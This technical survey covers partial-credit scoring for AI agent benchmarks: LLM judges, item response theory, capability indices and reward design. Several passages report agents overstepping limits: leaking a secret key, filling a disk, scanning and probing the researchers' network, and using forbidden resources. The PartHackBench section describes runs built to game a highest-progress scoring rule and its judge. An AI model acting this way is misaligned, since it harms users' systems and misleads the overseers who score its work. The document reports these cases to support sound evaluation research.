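Counting abstentions as failures widened the average gap between passing and failing runs from 0.34 to 0.45, on a version of the score that also includes the official verdict. The researchers still kept the original rule because missing evidence does not show that the agent failed. Their choice seems right for measuring what the agent did, but someone deciding whether to rely on the work may prefer to count abstentions as failures.

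To test whether the judge used the evidence, the researchers replaced the decisive value in a log with a plausible wrong one. The judge stopped answering yes in 78% of cases and accepted the wrong value in the other 22%. On software-repair tasks from SWE-bench, it abstained on 42% of the items and gave the successful and failed runs the same score in 58 of 74 pairs. An execution log often can't show whether a fix is correct, so these tasks still need tests.

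The checklist also changed the apparent effect of giving agents a "skill", a set of written instructions for a type of task. In 879 pairs of runs, the agent failed both with and without the skill. With the skill, the partial score rose by more than 0.10 in 21% of these pairs and fell by more than 0.10 in 19%. The researchers interpret these changes as effects that binary scoring hides. But luck in individual runs would also produce about as many rises as falls, so these changes are weak evidence about the skills.

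### Estimating a grader's severity

When the checklist judge graded the same runs a second time, it gave nearly the same scores, with an agreement of 0.91. Scores from a different model had a rank correlation of only 0.62 with the original judge's. A judge can therefore be consistent with itself and still apply a different standard from another judge.

Item response theory can estimate differences in severity between judges. In the graded response model, each mark has a threshold, and a severe judge has high thresholds. Suppose two judges mark the same checkpoint with a slope of 1 and thresholds of 0 and 0.4. For a run of quality 0, the first judge gives a pass with a probability of 50% and the second with a probability of 40%. If both judges have marked the same runs, the model can estimate the 0.4 difference from their marks, because the quality of each run is the same for both. If one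 judge marked only agent A and the other only agent B, a difference in severity would be indistinguishable from a difference in ability.

Choi and colleagues applied the model to seven language-model judges that rated texts and images. They gave each judge four versions of its instructions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with some synonyms. In the model, they gave each version its own slope and thresholds but kept the quality of each text or image the same across versions. They fitted each judge separately, so their study measures how each judge changes with its instructions but doesn't compare severity between judges. An evaluator could fit several judges together in the same way.

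They set two minimum standards. The spread of quality among items with the same rating should vary by no more than about 10% between versions, and at least 70% of the variation in estimated quality should be real rather than measurement error. No judge met both standards on all 20 criteria, and GPT-4o met them on six. No judge met both on any of the six image criteria. The judges' ratings correlated with human ratings at only 0.2 to 0.5 for texts and close to zero for images.

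More detailed instructions made most judges less sensitive to wording. A five-point scale measured quality more reliably than a three-point one, but a seven-point scale brought no consistent further improvement. The judges were mostly older models rating short texts and pictures, so the exact figures may not apply to current models that mark agents' work. An evaluator could still run the same test by rewording a rubric's instructions and marking a sample of runs again.

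Small differences between agents need this kind of check. If the slope is 1, changing a judge's threshold by 0.2 moves scores near 50% by about five points. In another report from December 2025, OpenAI said GPT-5.2 Thinking scored one point below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the ten-paper version of PaperBench. Judging errors alone would give each of those averages a standard error of nearly four points if the errors are as closely related as in the earlier example.

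Using the same judge for every agent prevents its overall severity from favouring any of them, but the judge may still prefer a particular agent's style. In *PAPERBENCHX*, GPT-5.6 Sol marks all the criteria that need scientific judgement, and one of the ten agents it marks is built on the same model. An evaluator could check for favouritism by having experts mark a sample of each agent's submissions and estimating *s* and *f* separately for each agent. If the judge passes 90% of satisfied leaves for two agents but wrongly passes 5% of unsatisfied leaves for one and 15% for the other, two submissions that both deserve 40% will score 39% and 45%.

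## Item response models already used on language models and agents

Researchers have fitted item response models to hundreds of language models and to the coding agents on several public leaderboards. Most of this work uses results marked right or wrong. A 2024 study of school mathematics used the generalized partial credit model (GPCM), and two newer methods accept scores between 0 and 1. Choi and colleagues applied the graded response model to language models acting as judges. None of these studies fits a partial-credit model to agent runs.

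### Coding agents, pass or fail

The closest work to such a fit is on coding. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) fitted the Rasch model to public results from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO, a benchmark in which agents make programs run faster. Its aim was to predict whether an agent would succeed on a task without running the agent. Testing one agent on all of SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500 on average, and the designer of a new benchmark may have no results at all.

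Their pass/fail data had already lost some detail. GSO passes a program only if it reaches at least 95% of the speed of an expert's version, so a program that reaches 90% fails. On Terminal-Bench, where agents attempt each task several times, Ge and colleagues recorded a pass if at least half of the attempts succeeded, so an agent that succeeds in 60% of its attempts gets the same mark as one that always succeeds.

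The Rasch model can estimate a task's difficulty only after some agents have tried it. To predict the difficulty of untried tasks, Ge and colleagues represented each task as a list of numbers. Some came from an embedding, a language model's numerical representation of a text. Others were a language model's ratings of the task on 15 qualities, such as how much specialist knowledge it needs and how easy it is to check the result. They derived these numbers from the problem statement, the developer's fix, the tests and the state of the code. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts difficulty from the numbers, and used the predicted difficulty in the Rasch model.

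They also split each agent's ability into a part for the language model and a part for the software around it:

P(pass) = σ(θ(model) + θ(software) − δ)

If a model has an ability of 1.0 and two agent programs add 0.2 and 0.8, the model has a 43% chance of passing a task of difficulty 1.5 with the first program and a 57% chance with the second. The same agent seldom appears on two leaderboards, but the same model or program often does, so estimating their contributions separately can link benchmarks that have few agents in common. It also predicts results for combinations of model and program that nobody has tested. The formula assumes that a program helps every model equally, which may be wrong for a program that a company has tuned to its own model.

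Ge and colleagues judged the predictions by AUC, the chance that a success had a higher predicted probability than a failure. On tasks left out of the fit, predictions from either set of numbers beat the baseline on all four benchmarks, and combining the two sets helped slightly. The item response predictions also beat the baselines on untested combinations of model and software and on benchmarks left out entirely. All these differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

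The baseline for new tasks was easy to beat because it gave an agent the same chance of success on every task. Beating it shows that the task descriptions contain some information about difficulty. AUC also measures only the order of the predictions, so halving the predicted odds of success on every task would not change it. A benchmark designer who relied on those halved odds would badly misjudge how many agents would pass.

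The split between model and software would work equally well in a partial-credit model, but getting the data is harder. Ge and colleagues point out that many major agent benchmarks don't publish results for each task, including PaperBench, which has some of the most detailed partial credit.

### Whether one ability is enough

The item response models described so far give each agent a single ability. Two larger studies of question-and-answer benchmarks suggest that this is often too simple. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted item response models to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the differences between the language models: how strictly they refuse requests, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context.

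Ai2's *BenchMIRT* analysed 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. The method found two main dimensions, safety and general reasoning, without using information about what each benchmark was supposed to measure. Ai2 found the same two dimensions when it repeated the analysis. On WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge, models with stronger reasoning got lower scores, because the benchmark gives higher scores to models that refuse or fail to answer. An item response model with only one ability dimension would give such questions a negative slope, and an analyst might mistake them for faulty questions.

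Partial credit makes this problem more likely within a single task, as with the agent that was good at charts but very bad at tracing sources. An analyst can separate two dimensions with 34,000 questions, but with 50 agent tasks can usually only check for signs of a second one.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten adaptively chosen questions were enough to measure a model on several of the safety benchmarks, which cut the cost by 97 to 99%. Agent benchmarks can't easily copy this use of item response theory, because a benchmark with 50 long tasks has far fewer redundant items to drop.

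### Partial credit on school mathematics

Fang and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro-Vision questions from TIMSS 2011, an international mathematics test for eighth-graders. They modelled multiple-choice questions with a two-parameter curve plus a term for lucky guesses, and open questions marked right or wrong with the ordinary two-parameter curve. For open questions with part marks, they used the GPCM, usually with three categories: incorrect, partly correct and correct. All the questions shared one ability scale.

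This is the standard way to combine binary and partial-credit items. An agent benchmark could use it to combine checkpoint tasks with tasks that have only a final test.

Two language models are far too few to estimate the difficulty of a question, let alone of each score step, so the difficulties had to come from the pupils' answers. Fang and colleagues could then compare the models with 56 human populations on the pupils' scale. The comparison is valid only if the questions' relative difficulty is the same for a language model as for a 13-year-old. If a model does unusually badly on questions with diagrams, for example, its estimated ability depends on how many of the questions have one.

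Agent evaluators can rarely estimate difficulties from human results in this way, so they have to estimate them from agents' results. METR lacks measured human times for most of its longest tasks, and a few human attempts per task would provide almost no information about the difficulty of each score step.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI avoids the shortage of data on single tasks by treating each benchmark as one item. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) assumes that

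average score on the benchmark = σ(α(C − D))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Those scores fill only 19% of the possible combinations, but models tested on several benchmarks link the rest.

Ho and colleagues interpret a benchmark's slope as a sign of how widely its tasks vary in difficulty, which is not what a task's slope means in the two-parameter model. If every task follows a Rasch curve with a slope of 1, and the difficulties have a standard deviation of 3, the average of those curves has a slope of only about 0.5. A benchmark can therefore have a shallow slope even if nothing is wrong with its tasks.

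The formula predicts scores fairly well, explaining an average of 71% of the variation (R² = 0.71) for benchmarks with more than 25 scores. But its errors have a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues also think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models had yet scored well.

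The original fit minimised squared errors, so a miss of five points counted the same at any level, even though going from 94% to 99% takes an increase of 1.8 in log odds, compared with 0.2 for going from 50% to 55%. The 2026 version uses Bayesian estimation, which produces a range of plausible values for each capability. Epoch AI made the change to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). It now assumes that scores vary around their expected value according to a beta distribution, which covers numbers between 0 and 1. Each benchmark has its own level of noise, and the noise shrinks as the expected score approaches 0 or 1.

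The index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. On this scale, ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points of capability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 points in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The formula predicts that a model at that level would score 91% on WeirdML and 99.7% on ARC-AGI, so a stronger model could score almost no higher on ARC-AGI.

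A beta distribution can't produce exact zeros or ones, so Epoch AI replaces them with 0.001 and 0.999. The choice of replacement values can affect a model's estimated ability. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21 and a noise level of 0.1, a perfect score entered as 0.999 and considered alone fits best if the model is 21 points above the benchmark's difficulty, compared with 17 points if the score is entered as 0.99. The model's other scores reduce the effect, but the forum post *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) raises this as a weakness of the new version. The same problem arises with scores of zero, which many agents get on hard benchmarks under binary scoring.

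### Binary and partial-credit benchmarks in one fit

The ECI formula uses only an agent's average score on a benchmark, so it treats a pass rate of 0.2 and an average partial score of 0.2 the same. Changes in the benchmark's fitted difficulty and slope can account for much of the difference between pass rates and partial scores. On OSWorld 2.0, the best agent in June finished 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%, or −1.35 and 0.19 in log odds. With a slope of 1, partial credit would lower the benchmark's difficulty by about 1.5, and the agent's estimated capability wouldn't have to change. In log odds, GPT-5.5 was 0.55 behind this agent on tasks finished and 0.21 behind on partial score, so the fit would probably also give the partial scores a lower slope.

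A logistic curve may even fit fraction scores better than completion rates. In the earlier example of a briefing worth three points, the log odds of the expected fraction score rise by 0.8 to 0.9 for each unit of ability from −1 to 3, while the log odds of full marks rise much less steadily. If agents earn points as the partial credit model (PCM) assumes, a logistic index built on completion rates would distort the ability scale more than one built on fraction scores.

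A benchmark's difficulty and slope can't account for a scoring rule that changes the order of the agents. Suppose agent P is half a unit above average at making progress and half a unit below average at finishing, while agent F is the reverse. If each takes as many binary benchmarks as partial-credit ones, all with the same slope and noise, they tie. If both take three partial-credit benchmarks and one binary one, P comes out half a unit ahead, and F leads by the same amount if the mixture is reversed. In a table that is four-fifths empty, agents will often have taken different mixtures, so part of the gap between them will come from the scoring rules.

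The scoring rule can also affect which models the index includes. Epoch AI requires at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 for each model. None of the seven agents tested on the KNOWS web benchmark had a success rate in that range, but all seven had checkpoint fractions in it.

For benchmarks that report both a success rate and a fraction score, the index can be fitted once with each type of score to see which models' estimates change. Entering both scores in the same fit would be a mistake, because they come from the same runs and one lucky or unlucky set of runs would count twice.

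Kinniment and colleagues describe the modelling method for METR's index, the MCI, in an appendix to their November update. The credit any such index gives for unfinished work depends on whether it uses scores from before or after the evaluator applies the pass marks.

### Fractions without categories

The most direct way to fit partial scores on single tasks is to put the fraction into the formula for pass or fail. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) did this for multiple-choice questions in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, using the probabilities that language models assigned to the correct option as the fractions. Those probabilities measure confidence in an answer, whereas an agent's fraction score measures progress on a task.

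The method chooses the abilities, slopes and difficulties that make this sum as large as possible over all results:

y × log μ + (1 − y) × log(1 − μ)

Here *y* is the observed score and μ is the average score that the two-parameter curve predicts. For a score of 1 or 0, the formula is the ordinary log likelihood. A score of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a pass and 0.2 of a failure. The estimates are sound as long as the curve predicts average scores correctly, however widely individual scores vary around them. METR's experiment with continuous scores in its time-horizon curve used essentially the same idea.

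The spread still matters for standard errors, because a fractional score usually varies less than a binary score with the same average. Takayama and Shimizu therefore calculate standard errors from the observed variation in the results, grouping responses by model when they estimate items and by item when they estimate abilities. In their simulations, adding models with probability scores improved the item estimates more efficiently than adding models with only right or wrong answers. Adding noisier binary results to a precise set of probabilities could make the estimates worse if every result had equal weight.

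The fractional method needs fewer parameters than the GPCM but does not estimate the probability of each score. Suppose an agent makes four runs on each of two tasks, scoring 0, 0, 1 and 1 on the first and 0.5 every time on the second. The fractional method treats these results as identical. The GPCM would give the middle score almost no probability on the first task and nearly all of it on the second, so the predicted chance of finishing would be about one half for the first and close to zero for the second. Evaluators need this distinction if they want to know how often an agent finishes, but may not need it if they only want to rank agents.

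The fractional method also assumes that a score of 0.8 is twice as good as 0.4. The GPCM suits checkpoints better because it gives each step its own difficulty, and the last 20% of a task may be much harder than the first 20%.

Takayama and Shimizu's way of combining the two types of result would need a change to work for agents. They assume that a model's average probability score equals its chance of answering correctly. An agent's average fraction score is normally higher than its chance of finishing. In the briefing example, one agent has an average score of 45% and a 5% chance of finishing. If one evaluator recorded fraction scores on this task and another recorded completions, a fit with one difficulty for both would make the first evaluator's agents look much stronger. The fit would need a separate difficulty, and probably a separate slope, for each scoring rule. Even with multiple-choice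 questions, Takayama and Shimizu found systematic shifts in ability between two leaderboards that tested models in different ways.

### Preparing agent runs for a partial-credit fit

A GPCM fit needs a table with one row for each run. It might look like this:

| Model | Software | Task | Family | Run | Checkpoints | Category | Ended by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | Expense report | Finance | 1 | 8 of 10 | 2 | Agent |
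| X | 1 | Expense report | Finance | 2 | 10 of 10 | 3 | Agent |
| X | 2 | Expense report | Finance | 1 | 3 of 10 | 1 | Step limit |
| Y | 1 | Briefing | Writing | 1 | 0 of 3 | 0 | Agent |

Model and software have separate columns so that the analyst can split ability between them, as Ge and colleagues do. A second table should record the mark for each checkpoint and the versions of the task and grader. If a task or grader changes, the old and new versions count as different items. If a run ended because a server crashed, its score should be recorded as missing. A run that hit the step limit should keep its score, as long as every agent had the same limit.

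The category column contains merged scores. In this example, 0 means no checkpoints, 1 means one to four, 2 means five to nine, and 3 means all ten. Merging is necessary because each score step needs enough runs on both sides of it. For agents of similar ability and a slope of 1, the standard error of a step difficulty is roughly

√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs in the two neighbouring categories. Suppose 17 agents make one run each and their scores are spread evenly. With 11 possible scores, the standard error is about 1.1, which is as large as many of the differences the model is supposed to find. With four categories it is 0.7, and with four categories and 100 agents it is 0.28.

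Merging also reduces the number of parameters. On 50 tasks with ten checkpoints each, the 17 agents would produce 850 runs. The GPCM needs 550 task parameters for the unmerged scores and 200 for four categories, compared with 100 for a binary two-parameter model or the fractional method. Full completion should stay a separate category, since otherwise the model can't predict it. The analyst should choose the groups from the counts before looking at the ability estimates. The GPCM changes its form when categories merge, so it is worth repeating the fit with a different grouping to see whether the agents' ranking changes.

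Running the same agent repeatedly is a poor substitute for testing more agents. Takayama and Shimizu note that repeating a query to a language model can reduce noise but doesn't create another independent respondent. If an agent's results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5 after the item response model accounts for its overall ability, eight runs provide about as much information about the task's difficulty as 1.8 independent runs. A few repeats are still useful for estimating that correlation.

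Old and new agents also need tasks in common. Otherwise, stronger new agents and easier new tasks explain the scores equally well, since adding the same number to every new agent's ability and every new task's difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. More common tasks make the comparison between old and new agents more precise, because some tasks become easier or harder relative to the others. If these changes have a standard deviation of 0.8, the comparison has a standard error of 0.36 with five common tasks and 0.16 with 25.

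Partial credit is especially useful for these linking tasks. If old agents never finish a task and new agents always do, binary results show only that the new agents are better. Partial scores show how far the old agents got, and with enough such tasks the item response model can estimate the size of the improvement. Public tasks are risky to use for linking because newer language models may have seen the answers in training.

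### Fitting and testing the model

For repeated runs, the GPCM needs the kind of shared term that Cong and colleagues used for graders. The probability of category *k* is proportional to

exp[a × ((θ + u − δ₁) + … + (θ + u − δₖ))]

where all of an agent's runs on a task share the same *u*, its particular strength or weakness on that task. The model assumes that the values of *u* follow a normal distribution around zero and estimates their spread. To fix the scale, the analyst can set two agents' abilities in advance, as Epoch AI does. The slopes should start from a common value and move away from it only where the data clearly require it. If every task has four categories, equal slopes are a reasonable starting point.

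It makes sense to test the model on simulated data before paying for the runs. The analyst picks abilities and difficulties, simulates results for the planned number of agents, tasks and runs, and checks how closely the model recovers them. Takayama and Shimizu repeated each simulation 100 times. If the errors in the ability estimates are larger than the gaps between the agents of interest, the plan needs more tasks or a simpler model.

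After fitting the model to the real data, the analyst should divide the agents into weak, middling and strong groups and compare the predicted and actual number of runs in each score category. Fewer runs than predicted in the middle categories may mean that the checkpoints pass or fail together. A slope near or below zero suggests a faulty task or grader. The analyst can also compare results on pairs of tasks. If agents that do unexpectedly well on one spreadsheet task also do unexpectedly well on the others, the benchmark probably measures more than one ability.

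These checks can't show that partial credit was worth the extra work. For that, the model has to predict new results better than simpler methods do. One test runs as follows:

1. Set aside all the tasks in one family, and estimate every agent's ability from the remaining tasks.
2. For each task set aside, use the results of half the agents to estimate its slope and difficulties, with the abilities fixed.
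3. Predict the chance that each of the other agents will finish the task.
4. Do the same with a binary two-parameter model, the fractional method, and plain averages of both pass rates and fraction scores.
5. Repeat until every family has been left out once, then compare the predictions with what happened.

Leaving out whole families, as Nguyen and Fithian did, keeps near-copies of a task from appearing in both the fitting and test data. All predictions should be for full completion, because a binary model can't predict anything else. For each task, the analyst therefore needs a logistic curve to convert averages into probabilities of full completion. The fractional method needs the same kind of curve because it predicts average scores.

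The comparison should use the natural logarithm of the probability that each method gave to the actual result, averaged over all runs. Unlike AUC, this penalises overconfidence. A method that gives a 1% chance to something that happens loses 4.6 points, while one that gives it 10% loses 2.3. To judge whether a difference is more than luck, the analyst can resample families and see how often the better method stays ahead.

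Partial credit should help most on tasks that agents rarely finish, so the scoring methods need to be compared separately on those tasks. If the GPCM predicts completion of these tasks no better than the binary model does, the early checkpoints probably measure something other than the ability to finish. If the GPCM predicts better than the binary model but no better than the average fraction score, the average is the better choice for agents that have all attempted the same tasks, because it is easier to calculate and explain.

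## How rules for partial credit differ and how each can mislead

An item response model takes checkpoint marks as its data, so it can't repair a rule that gives credit for the wrong things. The five scoring practices differ on almost every part of that rule. Here is one example of each:

| | Time horizons (METR) | Software repair (SWE-bench) | Web and office work (TheAgentCompany) | Security exercises (DeepRed) | Research replication (PaperBench) |
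|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What earns credit | Reaching the task's pass mark | Passing every test | Each checkpoint | Each milestone | Each requirement in the rubric |
| Who sets the weights | A formula based on the size of the task's family | Nobody, tasks count equally | Task authors, by importance | Nobody, milestones count equally | Rubric writers and an author of the paper, by importance |
| Does order matter? | No | No | No set order | Yes, there is one path | No |
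| Completion bonus | All of the credit | All of the credit | Half of the credit | None | None |
| Does lost progress cost marks? | Depends on the task's scoring program | Yes | Only where the check looks at the final state | No | Yes |
| Who grades | Programs, with human review of suspicious runs | Tests | Mostly programs, sometimes a language model | A language model | A language model |
| What the developers publish | Results for each task, and about 15% of the tasks | Tasks, tests and results for each task | Tasks, code and experiment results | Rubrics, logs and summaries | Code, but not results for each task |

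Benchmarks that test the same kind of work can also have different scoring rules. *OSWorld 2.0* checks the final state of the computer and ignores the order in which the agent did the work, while Kerboua and colleagues mark any criterion in WebArena-Pro as failed if its prerequisite failed.

### Weights

Suppose two agents each have to organise a one-day workshop for 60 registered guests. Agent C gets quotes, books a venue and emails directions to the guests. Agent D types up the guests' dietary needs and writes the programme, but never books a venue.

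| Checkpoint | Human minutes | Value to the organiser | Reached by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get quotes from three venues | 20 | 1 | C |
| Book a venue | 5 | 5 | C |
| Email directions | 5 | 2 | C |
| Type up dietary needs | 60 | 1 | D |
| Write the programme | 30 | 1 | D |

The lead changes with the weights:

| Weights | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Human minutes | 0.25 | 0.75 |
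| Value to the organiser | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Weighting by effort gives more credit to long routine work, and human effort is a poor guide to what agents find hard. Agents' average partial score was below 0.3 on 44% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that a skilled person should finish in under 30 minutes, and above 0.7 on only 11% of them. People can easily close a moving pop-up, for example, but an agent that works from occasional screenshots often clicks where the pop-up used to be.

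Weighting checkpoints by difficulty can mislead if the weights come from how often agents fail. A checkpoint that agents fail because a website keeps crashing would then get the highest weight. The weights also go out of date as agents improve, so scores from different years aren't comparable unless the evaluator recalculates the old scores.

Value seems the right basis when the score represents delivered work, but a checkpoint's value depends on the user and on what else the agent has done. Agent D's programme, for example, is worth little without a venue. A weighted sum can't reflect this because it gives each checkpoint the same credit regardless of the others. Prerequisites let the score account for such dependencies. If the programme depended on the booking, D would keep credit only for the dietary list, or 0.10 with the value weights.

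Equal weights can mislead because the score depends on how finely the task's author divides it. If typing up the dietary needs were split into two checkpoints, one for typing and one for checking, C and D would tie at three out of six. Li and colleagues use equal weights by default and give the final goal more weight when a task needs it. In *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, only 184 of the 2,716 evaluation steps check images. An agent could fail all 184 and still pass 93% of the steps, although the researchers found that failures on visual steps made documents unusable.

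The generalized partial credit model (GPCM) weights each task's points by a slope estimated from the data. A low slope for the workshop task could mean that its points depend mostly on luck, or that its author counted one achievement several times. It isn't evidence that the workshop matters less, because a booked venue is just as useful to the organiser even if the booking site works only half the time.

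The GPCM has one slope per task, so it also can't show how much the booking should count relative to the dietary list. That requires a model with a slope for each checkpoint and a shared task effect. Even then, the slopes depend on the rest of the benchmark. If most of the tasks are data entry, a task that requires negotiation may get a low slope because it measures a different skill.

*Partial Credit Models* gives the example of a questionnaire about skin-cancer risk. Hair colour should count according to how well it predicts the disease, not how many colours the form lists. The questionnaire's designer knows what the answers should predict, but the GPCM predicts whatever ability the tasks have in common, which may not be the one the evaluator cares about.

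### Points that every agent gets

Checkpoints that every agent reaches make the agents look closer together. Suppose every agent passes four of a task's ten checkpoints, such as opening the right program. If two agents earn 20% and 60% of the remaining credit, they score 0.52 and 0.76, so the better agent appears to have done about 1.5 times as much as the other instead of three times as much. The ranking doesn't change, but both agents would pass if the pass mark were 0.5.

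The developers of OSWorld 2.0 check that their checkpoints represent real progress and not shallow intermediate states. An evaluator can also measure the problem by running a very simple agent and rescaling the scores:

adjusted score = (score − simple agent's score) ÷ (1 − simple agent's score)

If the simple agent scores 0.4, the two agents' scores go back to 0.2 and 0.6. Easy checkpoints, like easy tasks, are still worth recording because failing one suggests that something has broken.

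### Other valid routes

A checkpoint that requires a particular method denies credit to agents that succeed another way. Suppose an agent can pass two of a task's five checkpoints only by using the usual method. An agent that finishes the task by a shortcut scores 0.6, while one that uses the usual method and fails at the last checkpoint scores 0.8.

Some benchmarks include such checks on purpose. About two thirds of the tasks in *The Hard Part Comes After Search* have steps that check which websites the agent visited, and some of the graders that Xu and colleagues wrote inspect the browsing history or the sequence of actions. Checking visits is reasonable if the user asked for facts from a particular source, since an agent might otherwise answer from memory, but the visit shouldn't matter if the user only wants the right answer.

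Checkpoints tied to particular pages or buttons can affect rankings because agents use different methods. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its budget on code, programming interfaces and direct changes to files, while Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on these and another 37% on the graphical interface. Such checkpoints would favour Opus even if the two agents produced identical results.

Checking only the final state can cause the opposite error. In an example from the OSWorld 2.0 paper, a task asks for the shortest walking route, and a grader that checks only the places along the way would accept a driving route. The developers therefore look for wrong solutions that earn credit as well as right ones that don't, partly by having two people solve each task and by running several agents on it. In *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, the language model that writes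 the checklist doesn't see the reference solution, so it is less likely to require that solution's steps.

When a task has several known routes, the evaluator can score a run against the checkpoints for each route and keep the highest score. A run that reaches the goal by a route nobody foresaw should still get full credit if the check on the final goal is reliable.

### Harmful steps

An agent can reach a milestone by doing something its user would never have allowed. In one OSWorld 2.0 run, an agent uploaded a project as instructed but also exposed a secret key in one of the files. In another, an agent saw that the disk had about 398 MB left, downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway and filled the disk. The benchmark covers such side effects in separate safety reports.

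Partial credit can also mislead in security exercises, because a list of milestones on the target machine would not record what the agent does to other systems. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* describes a run in which the target machine shut down but the agent kept going. It scanned the researchers' local network and began probing other systems before the researchers stopped it.

One way to penalize harmful actions is to subtract points, but an agent can still score higher by causing harm if, for example, leaking a key loses it 0.2 points and helps it earn another 0.3. Another is to set the whole score to zero, as Starace and colleagues did for the 10 of 646 runs in which agents used forbidden resources. This removes the incentive to break the rules, but it also gives a capable agent that cheated the same score as one that did nothing.

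*Grounded Checklist Partial Credit* reports the partial score alongside a second measure that is 1 if the judge found no violated item and 0 otherwise. This keeps many satisfied items from masking one fatal mistake. But the second measure covers only items on the checklist, so a leaked key would count only if someone had listed it.

An evaluator who wants to measure ability should keep the score and record the violation next to it. If the aim is to measure the value of the work, a serious violation should outweigh any number of milestones.

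Evaluators will sometimes disagree about what counts as a violation. OSWorld 2.0 reports that in 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the agents bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of tasks and extracted hidden application data in about 14%. The paper calls this a safety concern. But editing a file directly can be a legitimate shortcut, so the task instructions should list any forbidden methods.

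### When developers train on the score

Developers can use a benchmark's score as a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat what it did in its better attempts. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a group of attempts that all fail teaches the model nothing. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, add a progress term to the reward:

S = R + c × (progress at the end − progress at the start)

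Here *R* is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise, progress is the share of checks passed, and *c* is the weight given to progress. The researchers set *c* to 0.5 and count only checks that fail at the start, so an agent that does nothing scores 0. In one example, an agent has to move a wake-up alarm to 06:00 and switch off two others, "Gym" and "Work". If it only reads the list of alarms, it scores 0. If it moves the alarm and switches off "Gym" but forgets "Work", it scores 0.5 × 2/3, or 0.33. If it makes all three changes, it scores 1.5.

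Ma and colleagues prove that a successful attempt always scores higher than a failed attempt at the same task. If progress starts at 0, a successful attempt scores 1 + *c*. A failed attempt scores at most *c*, even if it passes every check in the progress term, so the difference is at least 1 for any positive *c*.

Setting *c* to 1 and dividing by 2 gives TheAgentCompany's score, so the proof applies to that score too. Xu and colleagues chose the bonus to give agents a strong incentive to finish.

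The guarantee covers single attempts, not averages. The average score of a strategy is

average S = chance of success + c × average progress

A second proof covers tasks that some strategy can complete with certainty. Such a strategy gets the highest possible value of both terms, 1 for success and *c* for progress. Any strategy that sometimes fails averages less than 1 for success and can't make up the loss, because its progress term can't exceed *c*. The strategies with the highest average score are therefore exactly those that always succeed, with or without the progress term.

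The proof fails when no strategy can complete the task with certainty. Suppose an agent can choose between a gamble that completes the task 20% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing, and a cautious strategy that always passes 80% of the checks but never completes the task. The gamble averages 0.2 + 0.2*c* and the cautious strategy averages 0.8*c*, so caution scores higher whenever *c* is above one third. With ProCredit's value of 0.5, the gamble averages 0.30 and caution averages 0.40, so training would push the agent toward a strategy that never succeeds.

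Ma and colleagues regard this trade-off as the purpose of scoring partial completion. The trade-off makes sense if someone can use work that is 80% finished. If unfinished work is worthless, *c* should be small, or the reward should depend only on success.

The researchers trained their models on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps where every task has a reference solution and the apps respond predictably, so the second proof applies. But that proof describes the best possible strategy, which a model may never find in training. On the hardest agent benchmarks, where even leading agents fail most tasks, the trade-off is likely to matter in practice.

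The AppWorld results don't show much harm from the progress term, or much benefit from adding it only to the final score. These are completion rates on test tasks with apps the models had seen in training, averaged over three training runs:

| Reward | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 66.3% | 72.8% | 75.0% |
| Success plus final progress | 65.4% | 74.8% | 76.4% |
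| ProCredit | 71.5% | 78.2% | 78.7% |

The method in the middle row scores each attempt the same way ProCredit does. The gain comes from ProCredit also giving credit to the particular turn, or round of tool use, in which the agent made progress. A benchmark that reports only a final partial score doesn't identify that turn.

ProCredit also takes away credit when a turn undoes earlier progress, so switching an alarm off and on again earns nothing overall. A rule that keeps the highest progress reached lacks this protection. Yang, Xie and Xiong (2026) tested this in *PartHackBench* by asking a language model to produce runs that would exploit the rule, then comparing each with an honest run that ended with the same goals met. They found suitable pairs for 15 of 18 tasks, and the exploiting runs scored 0.25 higher on average. When they instead had an honest run undo some of its work, the highest-progress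 score did not fall in any of 14 cases.

Scoring the final state avoids both problems, since runs that end with the same goals met get the same score. A language model that judged the same runs was off by 0.02 on average, but by 0.07 when the exploiting runs targeted that judge. Yang and colleagues asked for these exploits, so their results don't show how often agents would find them unprompted. But reinforcement learning searches for whatever raises the reward, so highest-progress scores are risky for training.

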